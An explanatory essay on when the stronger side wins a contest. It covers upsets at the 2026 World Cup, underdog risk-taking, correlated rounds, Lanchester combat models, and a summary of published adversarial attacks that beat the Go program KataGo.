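This result seems to count against underdogs. The organisers had arranged the draw so that these four teams could not meet before the semi-finals if they won their groups, which made it more likely that all four would get that far. Each still had to win three knockout matches to do so. If each team had an 80% chance of winning each match, all four would reach the semi-finals only about 7% of the time. At 90%, they would do so about 28% of the time. The result suggests that the best teams were strong favourites against most opponents,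 although one tournament is a small sample.

Individual matches were less predictable. Cape Verde, ranked 67th, held Spain to a 0–0 draw in its first World Cup match. It also drew with Uruguay and later took Argentina to extra time. *Larger World Cup led to predictions of lopsided affairs* (Azzoni, 2026) lists other early surprises, including 1–1 draws between Congo and Portugal and between Qatar and Switzerland.

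The Poisson model makes these draws less puzzling. Suppose Spain would average 2.5 goals against Cape Verde and concede 0.4, making it more than six times as likely to score the next goal. Cape Verde would still win 4% of matches and draw 13%, avoiding defeat about one time in six. If both teams scored ten times as often, Cape Verde would almost always lose. A tournament with many such mismatches should produce a few famous results even if no weak team is better than its ranking.

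The final showed even more clearly how a weaker side can stay level when goals are rare. Analysts measure a team's chances by its *expected goals*, the sum of each shot's probability of going in. Bleacher Report puts Argentina's expected goals for the first 90 minutes at 0.00. A commentator on PBS described how Spain trapped Argentina in its own half and still struggled to score. Under the Poisson model, a team with 1.5 expected goals fails to score 22% of the time. When that happens, its opponent can reach extra time without a single good chance of its own, and may then win on penalties.

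Spain needed little luck in defence. It conceded one goal in eight matches, as The Ringer (2026) notes, and allowed fewer expected goals than any other champion since 1966. Yet before the tournament, the sports data company Opta gave Spain only a 16.1% chance of winning, which still made it the favourite ahead of France with 13% (razomua.media's *Algorithm vs. Intuition*). If we ignore the small risk of going out in the group stage, 16.1% corresponds to a 69% chance of winning each of the five knockout matches. Forecasters at Liverpool also favoured Spain but expected it to meet England, which finished third, in the final (University of Liverpool's *Is it Euro 2024 all over again?* (2026)).

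For single matches, the small forecasting site uanalyse reports that the 90-minute result it rated most likely, whether a win for one side or a draw, was correct in 62 of the 104 matches (60%) and wrong in the other 42. The Poisson model gives a similar figure for a match that averages 1.8 goals to 0.8, which the favourite wins 61% of the time. The typical match was therefore probably more one-sided than the example at the start of this section.

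### Is soccer becoming more predictable?

Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner found that the top division of English club soccer became less competitive over the 60 years to 2005, with upsets growing rarer. Baseball became slightly more competitive over that period, and American football became much more competitive over the last 40 of those years. They attribute the English trend to successful clubs growing richer and stronger. American football works against this by sharing revenue between teams and giving the weakest ones the first choice of new players.

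This change happened because the better soccer clubs gained a larger edge in each round, not because matches had more rounds. The spread of talent can therefore affect how often upsets happen within a single sport, just as it does between sports.

National teams cannot buy players from one another, so the same trend need not apply to the World Cup. Azzoni quotes coaches and players who believe the gaps between countries are closing because more players from small countries now join top leagues and good coaching has spread. He supports this with the first 24 matches of the 2026 tournament, in which the winning margins added up to 35 goals, the same as at that stage in 2022, although total goals had risen from 57 to 75. More goals should widen the margins through luck alone, so the teams may have been slightly more evenly matched than in 2022. But 24 matches are too few to establish a trend,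 and the top four teams reached the semi-finals.

The rise in average scoring, from 2.69 goals a match in 2022 to 2.96 in 2026, should have helped the favourites only slightly. For a team that scores 60% of the goals, it adds less than one percentage point to the chance of winning, if draws are split equally between the two teams.

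## Should the weaker side take risks and the stronger side avoid them?

The calculations so far treat each side's way of playing as fixed. But a weak soccer team can pull everyone back to defend and hope for one counterattack, and a tennis player who is being outplayed can hit second serves as hard as first ones. Plans like these often make the average result worse, but they can still make an upset more likely, because an underdog needs an unusual result to win and risky plans produce unusual results more often.

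### Expected deficit and spread

Suppose the final lead follows a bell curve, as it roughly does after many rounds. If the underdog expects to finish d points behind and the standard deviation of the lead is s, its chance of finishing ahead is

Φ(−d/s).

If an underdog expects to lose by 5 points and the final margin has a standard deviation of 5, it must beat its expected result by more than one standard deviation to win, which happens 16% of the time. A riskier plan might raise the expected deficit to 6 and the standard deviation to 8. The underdog would then lose by more on average, but it would need to beat its expected result by only three quarters of a standard deviation, so its chance of winning would rise to 23%. Extra risk helps when it raises the standard deviation by a larger percentage than the deficit, and in this example it raises them by 60% and 20%.

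| Plan | Expected lead | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog, ordinary | −5 | 5 | 16% |
| Underdog, risky | −6 | 8 | 23% |
| Underdog, reckless | −12 | 10 | 12% |
| Favourite, ordinary | 5 | 5 | 84% |
| Favourite, cautious | 4 | 3 | 91% |

The favourite, by contrast, should give up some of its expected lead if that reduces the standard deviation by a larger percentage. The right choice depends on which side would probably lose from the current position, so a strong team that is behind with a few minutes left should also take risks.

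The physicist Brian Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, applied this rule to basketball, where long-range shots are worth three points and closer ones two. He considers a team that makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, against an opponent that takes only two-point shots and makes 55% of them. Shooting only threes lowers the weaker team's average score by 10% and raises the variance of its score by 90%. Skinner finds that the switch improves the team's chance of winning only if it trails by more than about 0.39 points for each possession it has left, or about 8 points with 20 possessions left.

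Even then, the gains are small. If the team is 10 points behind with 20 possessions left, the normal approximation gives it a 2.9% chance of winning with twos and 3.3% with threes. If the score is level and the team is only a little weaker than its opponent, switching to threes cuts its chance from 38% to 30%.

Skinner also suggests that when very many plays remain, a team can ignore variance and maximize its average score. This is true of the two teams in his example but not of very unequal ones. When the score starts level, the weaker team's expected deficit and the average number of points it gives up by taking risks both grow in proportion to the number of plays, so their ratio stays the same. Against an opponent that made 80% of its two-point shots, the weaker team should shoot threes from the beginning, however long the game, though it would hardly ever win.

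### Bold play

A roulette player trying to double 50 dollars has a 47% chance of succeeding with a single 50-dollar bet, but only a 0.5% chance with one-dollar bets. Norton advises anyone who must play an unfair game to make the largest bets possible.

The casino takes its share of every dollar bet, so the player's chance of success falls as the total amount bet rises. The player ends with either $100 or nothing, so the chance of success is the average final sum divided by $100. That average is $50 minus the expected loss, which is 5.26% of all the money bet. A single $50 bet loses $2.63 on average, which leaves a 47.4% chance of success, while hundreds of $1 bets lose nearly all of the $50 on average.

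Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the general theory in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). They proved that if every bet pays even money and wins less than half the time, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching a target than *bold play*, which means betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Suppose each bet has about a 47% chance of winning. Someone with 25 dollars who wants 100 bets 25 and then, after a win, 50. This reaches the target 22% of the time, compared with 25% in a fair game and less than 0.1% with one-dollar bets. Someone with 75 dollars bets 25 and, after a loss, the remaining 50, which reaches the target 72% of the time.

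The proof assumes that the casino accepts bets of any size. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* considers the case where bet size is limited, in which always betting as much as possible may not be best.

A player with the odds in their favour should bet as little as possible each time, since smaller bets make the contest longer.

### Three ways to change the spread

Bold play makes each round riskier and also reduces the number of rounds. Outside a casino, a side can usually choose these separately, and it can also try to make its results diverge from its opponent's.

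Another of Skinner's examples shows how much riskier rounds can help. In a simplified game of American football, a team can run for 3 yards with a 90% chance of success, throw a short pass for 10 yards with a 25% chance, or throw a long pass for 50 yards with a 2% chance. The run gains the most on average and the long pass by far the least. But suppose the team needs 50 yards from its last ten plays. Ten runs gain at most 30 yards, while ten short passes gain the required 50 yards 8% of the time and ten long passes do so 18% of the time.

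The favourite wants safer rounds, and in basketball it can get them by fouling. A fouled player usually takes two free throws worth one point each, which have a lower variance than one shot worth two. Skinner shows that fouling can help a team with a comfortable lead even if free throws give its opponent more points on average, though the benefit is often tiny. For a team eight points ahead with ten possessions left on each side, the normal approximation puts the increase in its chance of winning at 97.8% to 98.1%. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (Skinner and Goldman, 2015) cites a study of the last seconds of games which found that a team three points ahead should generally foul rather than let its opponent attempt a three-point shot. *When Is 2 Better Than 3 in Basketball?* (Gjøen, Hvattum and colleagues) uses simulations to find situations in which a team should take fewer threes, even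 though threes now yield slightly more points on average.

A basketball team can reduce the number of rounds by holding the ball for the full 24 seconds the rules allow. In Skinner's example, both teams normally take 16 seconds per possession, and the weaker team makes 50% of its shots while the stronger makes 55%. If the weaker team stalls throughout a 48-minute game, each team has 72 possessions instead of 90, and the weaker team's chance of winning rises from 25% to 27%. The gain is small because the ratio of deficit to spread shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds. If stalling lowers the weaker team's shooting accuracy by one percentage point, its chance falls to 24%, lower than if it had played normally.

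The stronger team should play fast for the same reason, unless it is ahead near the end. A team that is behind needs time to catch up, so it has less reason to stall, though stalling can still help an underdog that trails by a few points with most of the game left. *Scoring dynamics across professional team sports* (2013) found that scoring rises sharply at the end of games, which suggests that leading teams seldom hold the ball just to use up time.

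Choosing a different approach from the opponent matters because luck that affects both sides equally cancels out. Two sailing boats that take the same route get the same wind, so the one behind tends to stay behind. If it crosses to the other side of the course, it may find better or worse wind. This makes the gap between the boats less predictable, even if the trailing boat's own finishing time is as predictable as before. The leader can respond by following it, which sailors call covering.

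Suppose two investors compete for the higher return over a year. Each return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the weaker investor expects to finish 5 points behind. If their returns have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 6.3 points and the weaker investor wins 21% of the time. If the returns are uncorrelated, the difference has a standard deviation of 14.1 points and the weaker investor wins 36% of the time. The weaker investor should therefore buy different shares from the stronger one, and the stronger investor should copy the weaker one's portfolio as closely as possible.

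### Replacing the goalkeeper

At the 1980 Winter Olympics, a team of American college players led the Soviet Union, which had dominated ice hockey for years, by 4–3 with ten minutes left and went on to win. A team that is behind can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, but the Soviet coach, Viktor Tikhonov, did not believe in this and his team had never practised it.

*Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) calculates when a team should pull its goalkeeper, using scoring rates from the 2015–16 season of the National Hockey League (NHL), the main North American league. In any ten seconds of normal play, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring. When one team pulls its goalkeeper, its chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%. The team then scores three times as often but concedes more than six times as often, which is a bad exchange if it wants to outscore its opponents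 over a season. But a team that is losing by one goal with a minute left is hardly worse off if it loses by two.

An ice hockey team trailing by one goal has about a 4% chance of scoring the next goal in the last minute if it keeps its goalkeeper on, and about a 10% chance if it takes him off. With 6 minutes and 10 seconds left, its chance of equalizing before conceding again is 19% if the goalkeeper stays on, 23% if he leaves for the last minute, and 29% if he leaves at once.

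Asness and Brown worked backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps, comparing the value of pulling the goalkeeper at each step with that of waiting. They found that a team one goal down should pull him with 6:10 left, and a team two down with 13 minutes left. Earlier than that, the team has enough time to equalize in normal play and can still pull him later. If a team two down pulls him and then scores with more than 6:10 left, it should put him back in goal until 6:10 remains.

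An underdog wants few rounds when the score is level, but once it is behind late in the game, it wants more, because it loses if nothing happens. Removing the goalkeeper in effect adds rounds, since it makes a goal by either side nearly five times as likely in any ten seconds. Asness and Brown find that if goals were half as common, a team one goal down should pull the goalkeeper with more than 12 minutes left.

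Their rates may be too favourable for a six-minute spell, because they come from moments that coaches chose, usually late in the game. If a team without its goalkeeper scored 25% less often than they assume, the best time to pull the goalkeeper would be about four minutes from the end. The scoring rate would have to be 60% lower to justify waiting until the last minute. The position of the puck also matters. Zaman and Tan, in *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, advise pulling the goalkeeper with 9:10 left if play restarts near the opponent's goal, but only in the last ten seconds if it restarts near the team's own. They assume that the opponent cannot score in the first ten seconds after a restart near its own goal, which slightly understates the risk.

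Beaudoin and Swartz, in *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, simulated matches in more detail, including penalties and home advantage. According to *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023), they too found that coaches usually wait too long. Coaches have since begun pulling goalies earlier, though still not as early as the mathematicians advise. The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* reports that the average time left when teams pulled the goalie rose from 1:13 in 2013–14 to 1:37 in 2020–21. Lambert (2026), a former NHL assistant coach, says the current guideline is two and a half minutes left when one goal down and about four when two down. Empty-net goals rose from 2.4% of all goals in 2005–06 to 7.0% early in the 2024–25 season (Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing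 the NHL* (2024)).

The benefit to a team is modest. Asness and Brown estimate it at about four league points over an 82-game season, compared with never pulling the goalkeeper. Urban Affairs' *Is it Time for NHL Coaches to Stop Pulling Their Goalies?* quotes a simulation study that found a gain of 1 to 1.5 points over the practice of the time, though the gain would disappear if every team did the same.

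### Does risk-taking pay in practice?

Trailing teams take more risks, but the evidence that this helps them is mixed. Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann (2010), in *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, studied a season of professional basketball and found that teams shot more threes when they were behind. In the vast majority of cases this did not improve their chances, and it helped only when they were far behind. This fits Skinner's example, in which the weaker team should switch to threes only when the deficit is large for the time left. Skinner and Goldman report that players also take more threes when they have a big lead, when they should take fewer.

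In soccer, *An Empirical Study on Risk Taking in Tournaments* (Grund and Gürtler, 2005) found that risky substitutions by coaches did not pay off. *Expectations as Reference Points* (Bartling, Brandes and Schunk, 2014) compared the state of each match with what betting odds had predicted. Coaches whose teams were doing worse than expected sent on more attacking players, and this made the expected result worse. *How does the past of a soccer match influence its future?* (2012) found that when the home team is one goal down after the 85th minute, the visitors become more likely to score again than the home team is to equalize. Attacking can be worthwhile even when the opponent is more likely to score, as the hockey example shows, but here the visitors scored more than usual in those minutes and the home team did not, so the home team had weakened its defence without getting more goals in return.

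Handball offers a cleaner test, because its coaches can swap the goalkeeper for an extra attacker at any time. Neuberg and Thiem (2022), in *Risk-taking in contests with heterogeneous players and intermediate Information*, examined about 600 matches in the top German league. The extra attacker raised a team's chance of scoring and its opponent's chance in the next attack by almost the same amount, so the tactic added risk with little effect on the average goal difference. Underdogs that used it early in a match won more often than similar teams that did not, and favourites that used it early won less often, as the theory predicts. Near the end, however, it helped favourites that were narrowly behind but had no clear effect for underdogs in that position. These comparisons rest on a few dozen teams at most, so the late result may be due to chance.

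In all these studies, some of the harm that seems to come from risk-taking may have happened anyway. Coaches gamble when they can see that things are going badly, for example because a key player is tired, and the data may not show this.

### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who is losing a war may keep fighting because he would be removed from power or killed if he settled. Political scientists call this *gambling for resurrection*. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) uses the phrase in a formal model of leaders who know more about a foreign intervention than their citizens do.

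Suppose that making peace now would cost the country 10 billion dollars and remove the leader from office. If he fights on, there is a 20% chance that the country recovers and loses nothing more, and an 80% chance of a worse defeat that costs 20 billion. Fighting on costs 16 billion on average, so the country should make peace. But the leader fights on because it gives him a 20% chance of keeping his office.

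The size of a defeat hardly matters in a hockey match, so the team is right to consider only its chance of winning. In a war, it matters a great deal to the population but much less to a leader who will lose power either way. Hockey coaches may have the opposite incentive to such a leader. Skinner notes that a very embarrassing loss could get a coach fired, which would explain why many coaches take less risk than their teams need.

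Contests for a single prize can produce similar behaviour outside war. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss found that participants competing for a prize kept gambling on projects that lost money on average. The theory they tested predicts the largest losses when projects are moderately unprofitable, because very unprofitable ones are not worth continuing even for the prize.

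In real wars it is hard to tell whether a leader is gambling to save himself or is just too optimistic, because both motives lead to the same choice. In January 1917 Germany's leaders, who doubted that they could win a long war, decided to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning. They hoped to starve Britain into peace within months and accepted that the United States would probably join the war, which it did in April. This looks like a gamble for resurrection, but the admirals had calculated in detail that the plan would work, so the leaders may have been too optimistic instead.

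### The opponent's reply and the value of waiting

The examples mostly assume that the opponent doesn't respond, but a defence that expects long shots will guard against them. Skinner models a team that makes nearly half of its threes if it seldom tries them, but only 10% if it tries nothing else. In the long run, this team does best when about 21% of its shots are threes, and it should go higher only when it is well behind with few possessions left. A risky tactic therefore works best when the opponent has had little time to prepare for it.

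A favourite that gives up too much of its edge for safety can also end up less likely to win. Lambert warns that hockey teams with a lead get into trouble when playing safe turns into sitting back, because the players stop moving and hesitate. By early January 2026, teams had come back from at least two goals down to win 71 of that season's 666 games, though many of those leads would have been lost even without cautious play.

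A weaker side may also do better by waiting if its deficit is likely to shrink. The underdog in the first example has a 16% chance of winning with its ordinary plan and 23% with the risky one. If its expected deficit would shrink by 2 points over the next year under either plan, those chances would rise to 27% and 31%, so it should put off the gamble. If the deficit would grow by 2 points instead, they would fall to 8% and 16%, so it should gamble now. A state that is falling behind a rival therefore has a stronger reason to risk a surprise attack than an equally weak state that is catching up.

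## When does a longer contest fail to favour the stronger side?

Under the majority rule, a side that wins 55% of rounds is almost certain to win a contest of 1,001 rounds. This calculation assumes that we know which side is better, that the rounds are independent, and that each side's chance of winning a round stays the same. If one of these assumptions is wrong, extra rounds may stop helping the stronger side and can even help the weaker one.

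### When we don't know which side is better

Suppose two chess clubs, A and B, play a match of 1,001 games, and we are 70% confident that A is the better club. The better club wins 55% of the games, ignoring draws. It is almost sure to win the match, but A's chance of winning is only about 70%, because there is a 30% chance that B is better.

| Games | Better club wins | Club A wins |
|---|---|---|
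| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 7 | 61% | 54% |
| 101 | 84% | 64% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 70% |

If we think one side is probably better, we can't be more confident that it will win than we are that it is better, however long the contest is.

A side can be favoured on average even when it is uncertain which side is stronger. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* considers an election in which Alice has the same chance of getting each vote, but that chance is equally likely to be anything between ε and 100%. Her chance of winning stays below 1 / (2(1 − ε)) for any number of voters. If ε is 10%, she gets each vote 55% of the time on average, but she wins less than 56% of elections.

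*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that, without evidence that the voters are competent, Condorcet's conclusion that a huge majority will be right is very unlikely to hold unless the more competent voters get more weight.

A long contest does help us learn, as it goes on, which side is better. In the chess example, each game by which a club leads multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 55/45, or about 1.22. If A falls ten games behind, our confidence that it is the better club should drop from 70% to 24%. If it goes ten games ahead, our confidence should rise to 95%. These figures depend only on the size of the lead, however many games it took to build.

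### When rounds share a cause

Rounds are linked when one cause affects several of them, as when a general relies on the same faulty maps in several battles. The correlation r between the results of two rounds measures this link. It is 0 if the rounds are independent and 1 if the same side always wins both.

Let v be the variance of a single round. The total over n rounds has a variance of nv from the rounds themselves, plus rv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different rounds. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average result:

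(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

Independent rounds would give the same variance if there were

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

of them. This is the *effective number* of independent rounds. As n grows, it approaches 1/r and never passes it. With a correlation of 0.05, even a million rounds are worth no more than 20 independent ones.

| Rounds | Effective number if r = 0.05 | Favourite wins, independent rounds | Favourite wins, r = 0.05 |
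|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.4 | 61% | 59% |
| 21 | 10.5 | 68% | 63% |
| 101 | 16.8 | 84% | 66% |
| 1,001 | 19.6 | over 99.9% | 67% |

The favourite in this table wins 55% of rounds on average. When the rounds are correlated, its chance of winning the contest levels off near 67% (by the normal approximation) as the number of rounds grows.

A correlation of 0.05 between rounds is easy to overlook because it changes the odds of a single round so little. If the favourite has won one round, its chance in any other is 57%, and if it has lost one, 52%. Over a whole contest, the effect is the same as if the favourite's chance per round varied from one contest to the next, with an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In about a third of contests that chance would be below 50%, so the usual favourite would be the weaker side and a longer contest would reduce its chance of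 winning. The same mathematics applies when it is uncertain which side is better.

The ceiling exists only if the same cause affects every round. Suppose conditions change completely after every ten rounds, and the correlation within each block of ten is 0.5. Each block is then worth 1.8 independent rounds. The favourite needs about 555 rounds to reach the 84% chance that 101 independent rounds would give it, but its chance keeps rising towards certainty as more rounds are added. A war fought over many years and in many places fits this pattern better than a campaign that depends on one plan does.

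The effective number is only a rule of thumb, because different shared causes can produce the same correlation. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) models a group in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. Let Δ be the difference between an independent voter's chances of supporting the right and the wrong answer. A large enough group will almost certainly be right, even when the leader is wrong, if

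π < Δ / (1 + Δ).

For voters who are right 55% of the time, Δ is 0.1 and the limit is one in eleven. If slightly fewer voters than this copy the leader, the independent voters outvote them when the leader is wrong. If slightly more do, the majority of a very large group follows the leader, so it is right only as often as the leader. The correlation between two votes is below 0.01 in both cases. *Bridging Dependence* finds no universal level of correlation below which the jury theorem is safe, partly because the correlation can differ between pairs of voters.

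Some contests have almost no such links. The German soccer study described earlier found no measurable sign that teams have good and bad days beyond what chance would produce, so the goals in a match probably share few causes apart from the teams' strengths.

### When early wins make later ones easier

Soldiers lost in one exchange of a battle can't fight in the next, so the side that is ahead becomes more likely to win the rounds that follow, whereas losing a point in tennis affects only the score.

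The English engineer Frederick Lanchester described this with a pair of equations in 1916. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Suppose R red units fight G green ones, and every unit can fire at any enemy. Each red unit destroys k green units an hour, and each green unit destroys m red ones, so

dR/dt = −mG and dG/dt = −kR.

Multiply the first equation by kR and the second by mG. The right-hand sides are then equal, so kR² and mG² fall at the same rate, and

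kR² − mG² = constant.

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so green runs out first. An army's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its number of units, a result called *Lanchester's square law*.

Suppose 1,000 units meet 900 equally good ones and fight until one side has none left. The larger army wins with √(1,000² − 900²), or about 436, survivors, and loses about 564 units to the smaller army's 900. If R and G are the numbers of units surviving on each side, R² − G² stays constant during the fight. This equals (R − G)(R + G), the lead times the total number of surviving units, so by the time half of all the units have gone, the larger army's lead has doubled from 100 to 200. An early lead therefore has time to grow, unlike one gained near the end.

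These equations do not include chance. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) adds it by removing one unit at a time at random, with each side's chance of making the next kill proportional to its current strength. If 12 units fight 10 equally good ones, the larger side wins 77% of the time. If the same units fought a series of even one-on-one duels, the larger side would win only 67% of the time.

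Kearney and Martin's approximation also shows that few of the rounds in a large battle are decisive, because the starting numbers almost always determine the result. When 120 units fight 100, the larger side wins 99% of the time. About 150 units fall before the battle ends, but in 98% of battles the smaller side never draws level.

When the armies start equal, the early rounds have a large effect on who wins. Suppose each has 100 units, and one side makes 13 of the first 20 kills. It now has 93 units against 87 and a 78% chance of winning. In a series of one-on-one duels, the same start would give it a 67% chance.

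A simpler invented example shows why further rounds do not correct an unlucky start. One side has a 55% chance of winning the first round. Each win then raises its chance in the next round by 5 percentage points, and each loss lowers it by 5, until one side is certain to win every round. This usually takes no more than a few dozen rounds. The initial favourite becomes that side 68% of the time, and further rounds do not change this. If its chance had stayed at 55%, a long enough contest would have made it almost certain to win overall.

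Compounding can help or hurt the side with better units, depending on whether it fights the whole enemy army at once or one part at a time. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. By the square law, red's strength is 4 and green's is 3, so red wins if the full armies fight at once. But if green can fight one half of the red army and then the other, green wins both battles and keeps 58% of its units.

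Lanchester also described a *linear law* for hand-to-hand combat, where extra soldiers have to wait their turn. Strength is then effectiveness times numbers, rather than numbers squared, so green would beat red by 3 to 2 even if red stayed together. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that a modest increase in numbers can make up for poor fighting skill under the square law but not under the linear one. MacKay adds that a small, technologically superior force may begin a battle under something like the linear law even when both sides can aim, because it has plenty of targets while most of its opponents can't engage it.

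Both laws leave out a lot. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that the basic model has no reinforcements and that chance makes real battles diverge from it. MacKay reports that the square law fits detailed records of battles such as Kursk rather poorly. He thinks this is to be expected, because good records tend to come from a series of small engagements rather than one continuous fight. The equations are more useful for showing how compounding works than for predicting a particular battle.

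### When the weaker side learns

So far we have assumed that the weaker side plays the same way throughout. But it may use the early rounds to find a weakness in its opponent, and a longer contest gives it more time to do so.

Suppose an underdog wins 10% of games until it discovers a flaw in the favourite's play, and 90% afterwards. If the discovery takes 100 games, the underdog will have won about 10 of them and will be far behind. After 200 games the two sides will be about level, and from then on the former underdog will pull ahead, so the favourite is better off with a short match.

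The board game Go provides a real example. KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person under normal conditions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly. They could test how its neural network responded to any position but had no access to the network's internal workings.

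The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

They repeated the training against the corrected program and got a much more robust attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home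 computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single ranking can describe these results, so KataGo's record against other opponents was useless for predicting this match. A longer match would only have made KataGo's defeat more certain, because the version that played could not learn from its losses.

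The trick also works without a computer's precision. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

These results depended on a great deal of practice in games that didn't count. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. A weaker side in a real contest may not have a copy of its opponent to practise on. It then has to learn from rounds that do count, and it needs a large enough stake to survive them.

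The stronger side can also learn. In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it on positions with such rings. Within months the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that looked ahead only a little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo examining about 4,000 positions per move, with a slightly different form of the same trick.

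Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained adversaries beat all three.

| Repair | Result against a new adversary | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | Adversary won 65% | 4,096 |
| The same with more positions added, version of May 2024 | Adversary won 56% | 65,536 |
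| Nine cycles of attack and repair | Adversary won 81% | 512 |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | Adversary won 78% | 65,536 |

The repairs had some effect. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that the adversary won only 27% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. The adversary that won 81% of games after nine cycles of repair won just 4% when its opponent examined 4,096 positions instead of 512. However, another adversary, trained for longer, won 42% even when its opponent examined 65,536.

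Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine cycles, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. Yet most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily learn to avoid. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirmed that the attack on the transformer and the one that won 81% of games both used the old flaw. One adversary found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

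Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two network designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 recorded games by the ring adversary, the combination lowered their measure of how likely the attack was to work from 70% to 24%. But a recorded opponent cannot adapt, and the earlier repairs failed against opponents that adapted. KataGo released transformer networks in the summer of 2026, and according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, they make fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That makes KataGo stronger in ordinary play, but Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that it removes the flaw.

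In July 2026 the top-ranked Korean player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with more conventional methods. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. According to a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he lost the first game badly and then changed his plan. In the second he chose an opening that filled much of the board early, to leave KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4½ points. He won the third by 11½, according to 천's *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (2026).

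Shin had learned from one defeat to protect his lead by giving KataGo fewer chances. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine and others had beaten it years earlier with the ring attack.

### Four questions to ask about a contest

Before relying on a contest's length to produce the right winner, it is worth asking:

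1. Who has the edge? Results against the same opponent are the best evidence, and a reputation earned against others can mislead.
2. Is the edge stable? Compare early results with recent ones, and ask whether either side can study the other and change its play before the contest ends.
3. Do rounds share causes? Divide past results into blocks and see how much the totals vary. A side that wins 55% of independent rounds will usually win between 50 and 60 in a block of 100. With a correlation of 0.05, the usual range is about 43 to 67.
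4. Do early rounds count more? They do if the loser of a round starts the next one with fewer soldiers, less money or a worse position.

A tennis match between two familiar opponents largely meets all four conditions. A new business competing with an established one may largely fail to meet them, because nobody knows yet whose product is better, the firms can copy each other, a recession would affect every month's sales, and the firm that gets ahead can spend more on advertising.

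## Do long wars go to the stronger side?

States have often lost wars to far smaller opponents, especially when the fighting dragged on, even though we might expect the many battles in a long war to let the better army win nearly every time. One reason is that a state can give up long before its army is exhausted. Another is that long wars tend to be those in which neither side was much better to begin with.

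### War as a random walk

Political scientists have often modelled a war as a single lottery, with better odds for the stronger side. In *Fighting Battles, Winning Wars* (1998), Alastair Smith instead modelled it as a random walk, a quantity that moves one step up or down at a time. In a simple version, two countries hold a line of forts between their capitals. The winner of each battle takes one fort, and a country with no forts left collapses.

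If the loser of each battle gives up one fort to the winner, and the war ends when one side has none left, the gambler's ruin formula gives each side's chance of winning the war. Suppose the stronger army has a 55% chance of winning each battle. If each side starts with five forts, the stronger army wins the war 73% of the time, and the war lasts 23 battles on average. If each side starts with ten, it wins 88% of the time, and the war lasts 76 battles on average.

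The better army's chance of winning a war rises with the number of forts each side has to lose, but for a given number of forts, it doesn't depend on how long the war lasts. Reversing every result in a sequence of battles that wins the war for the better army gives an equally long sequence that wins it for the other army. With five forts a side, the winner always has exactly five more victories than the loser. If the better army has a 55% chance of winning each battle, the first sequence is therefore (55/45)⁵, or about 2.7, times as likely as the second, however long they are. The better army thus wins 73% of the wars that end after 7 battles and 73% of those that end after 57.

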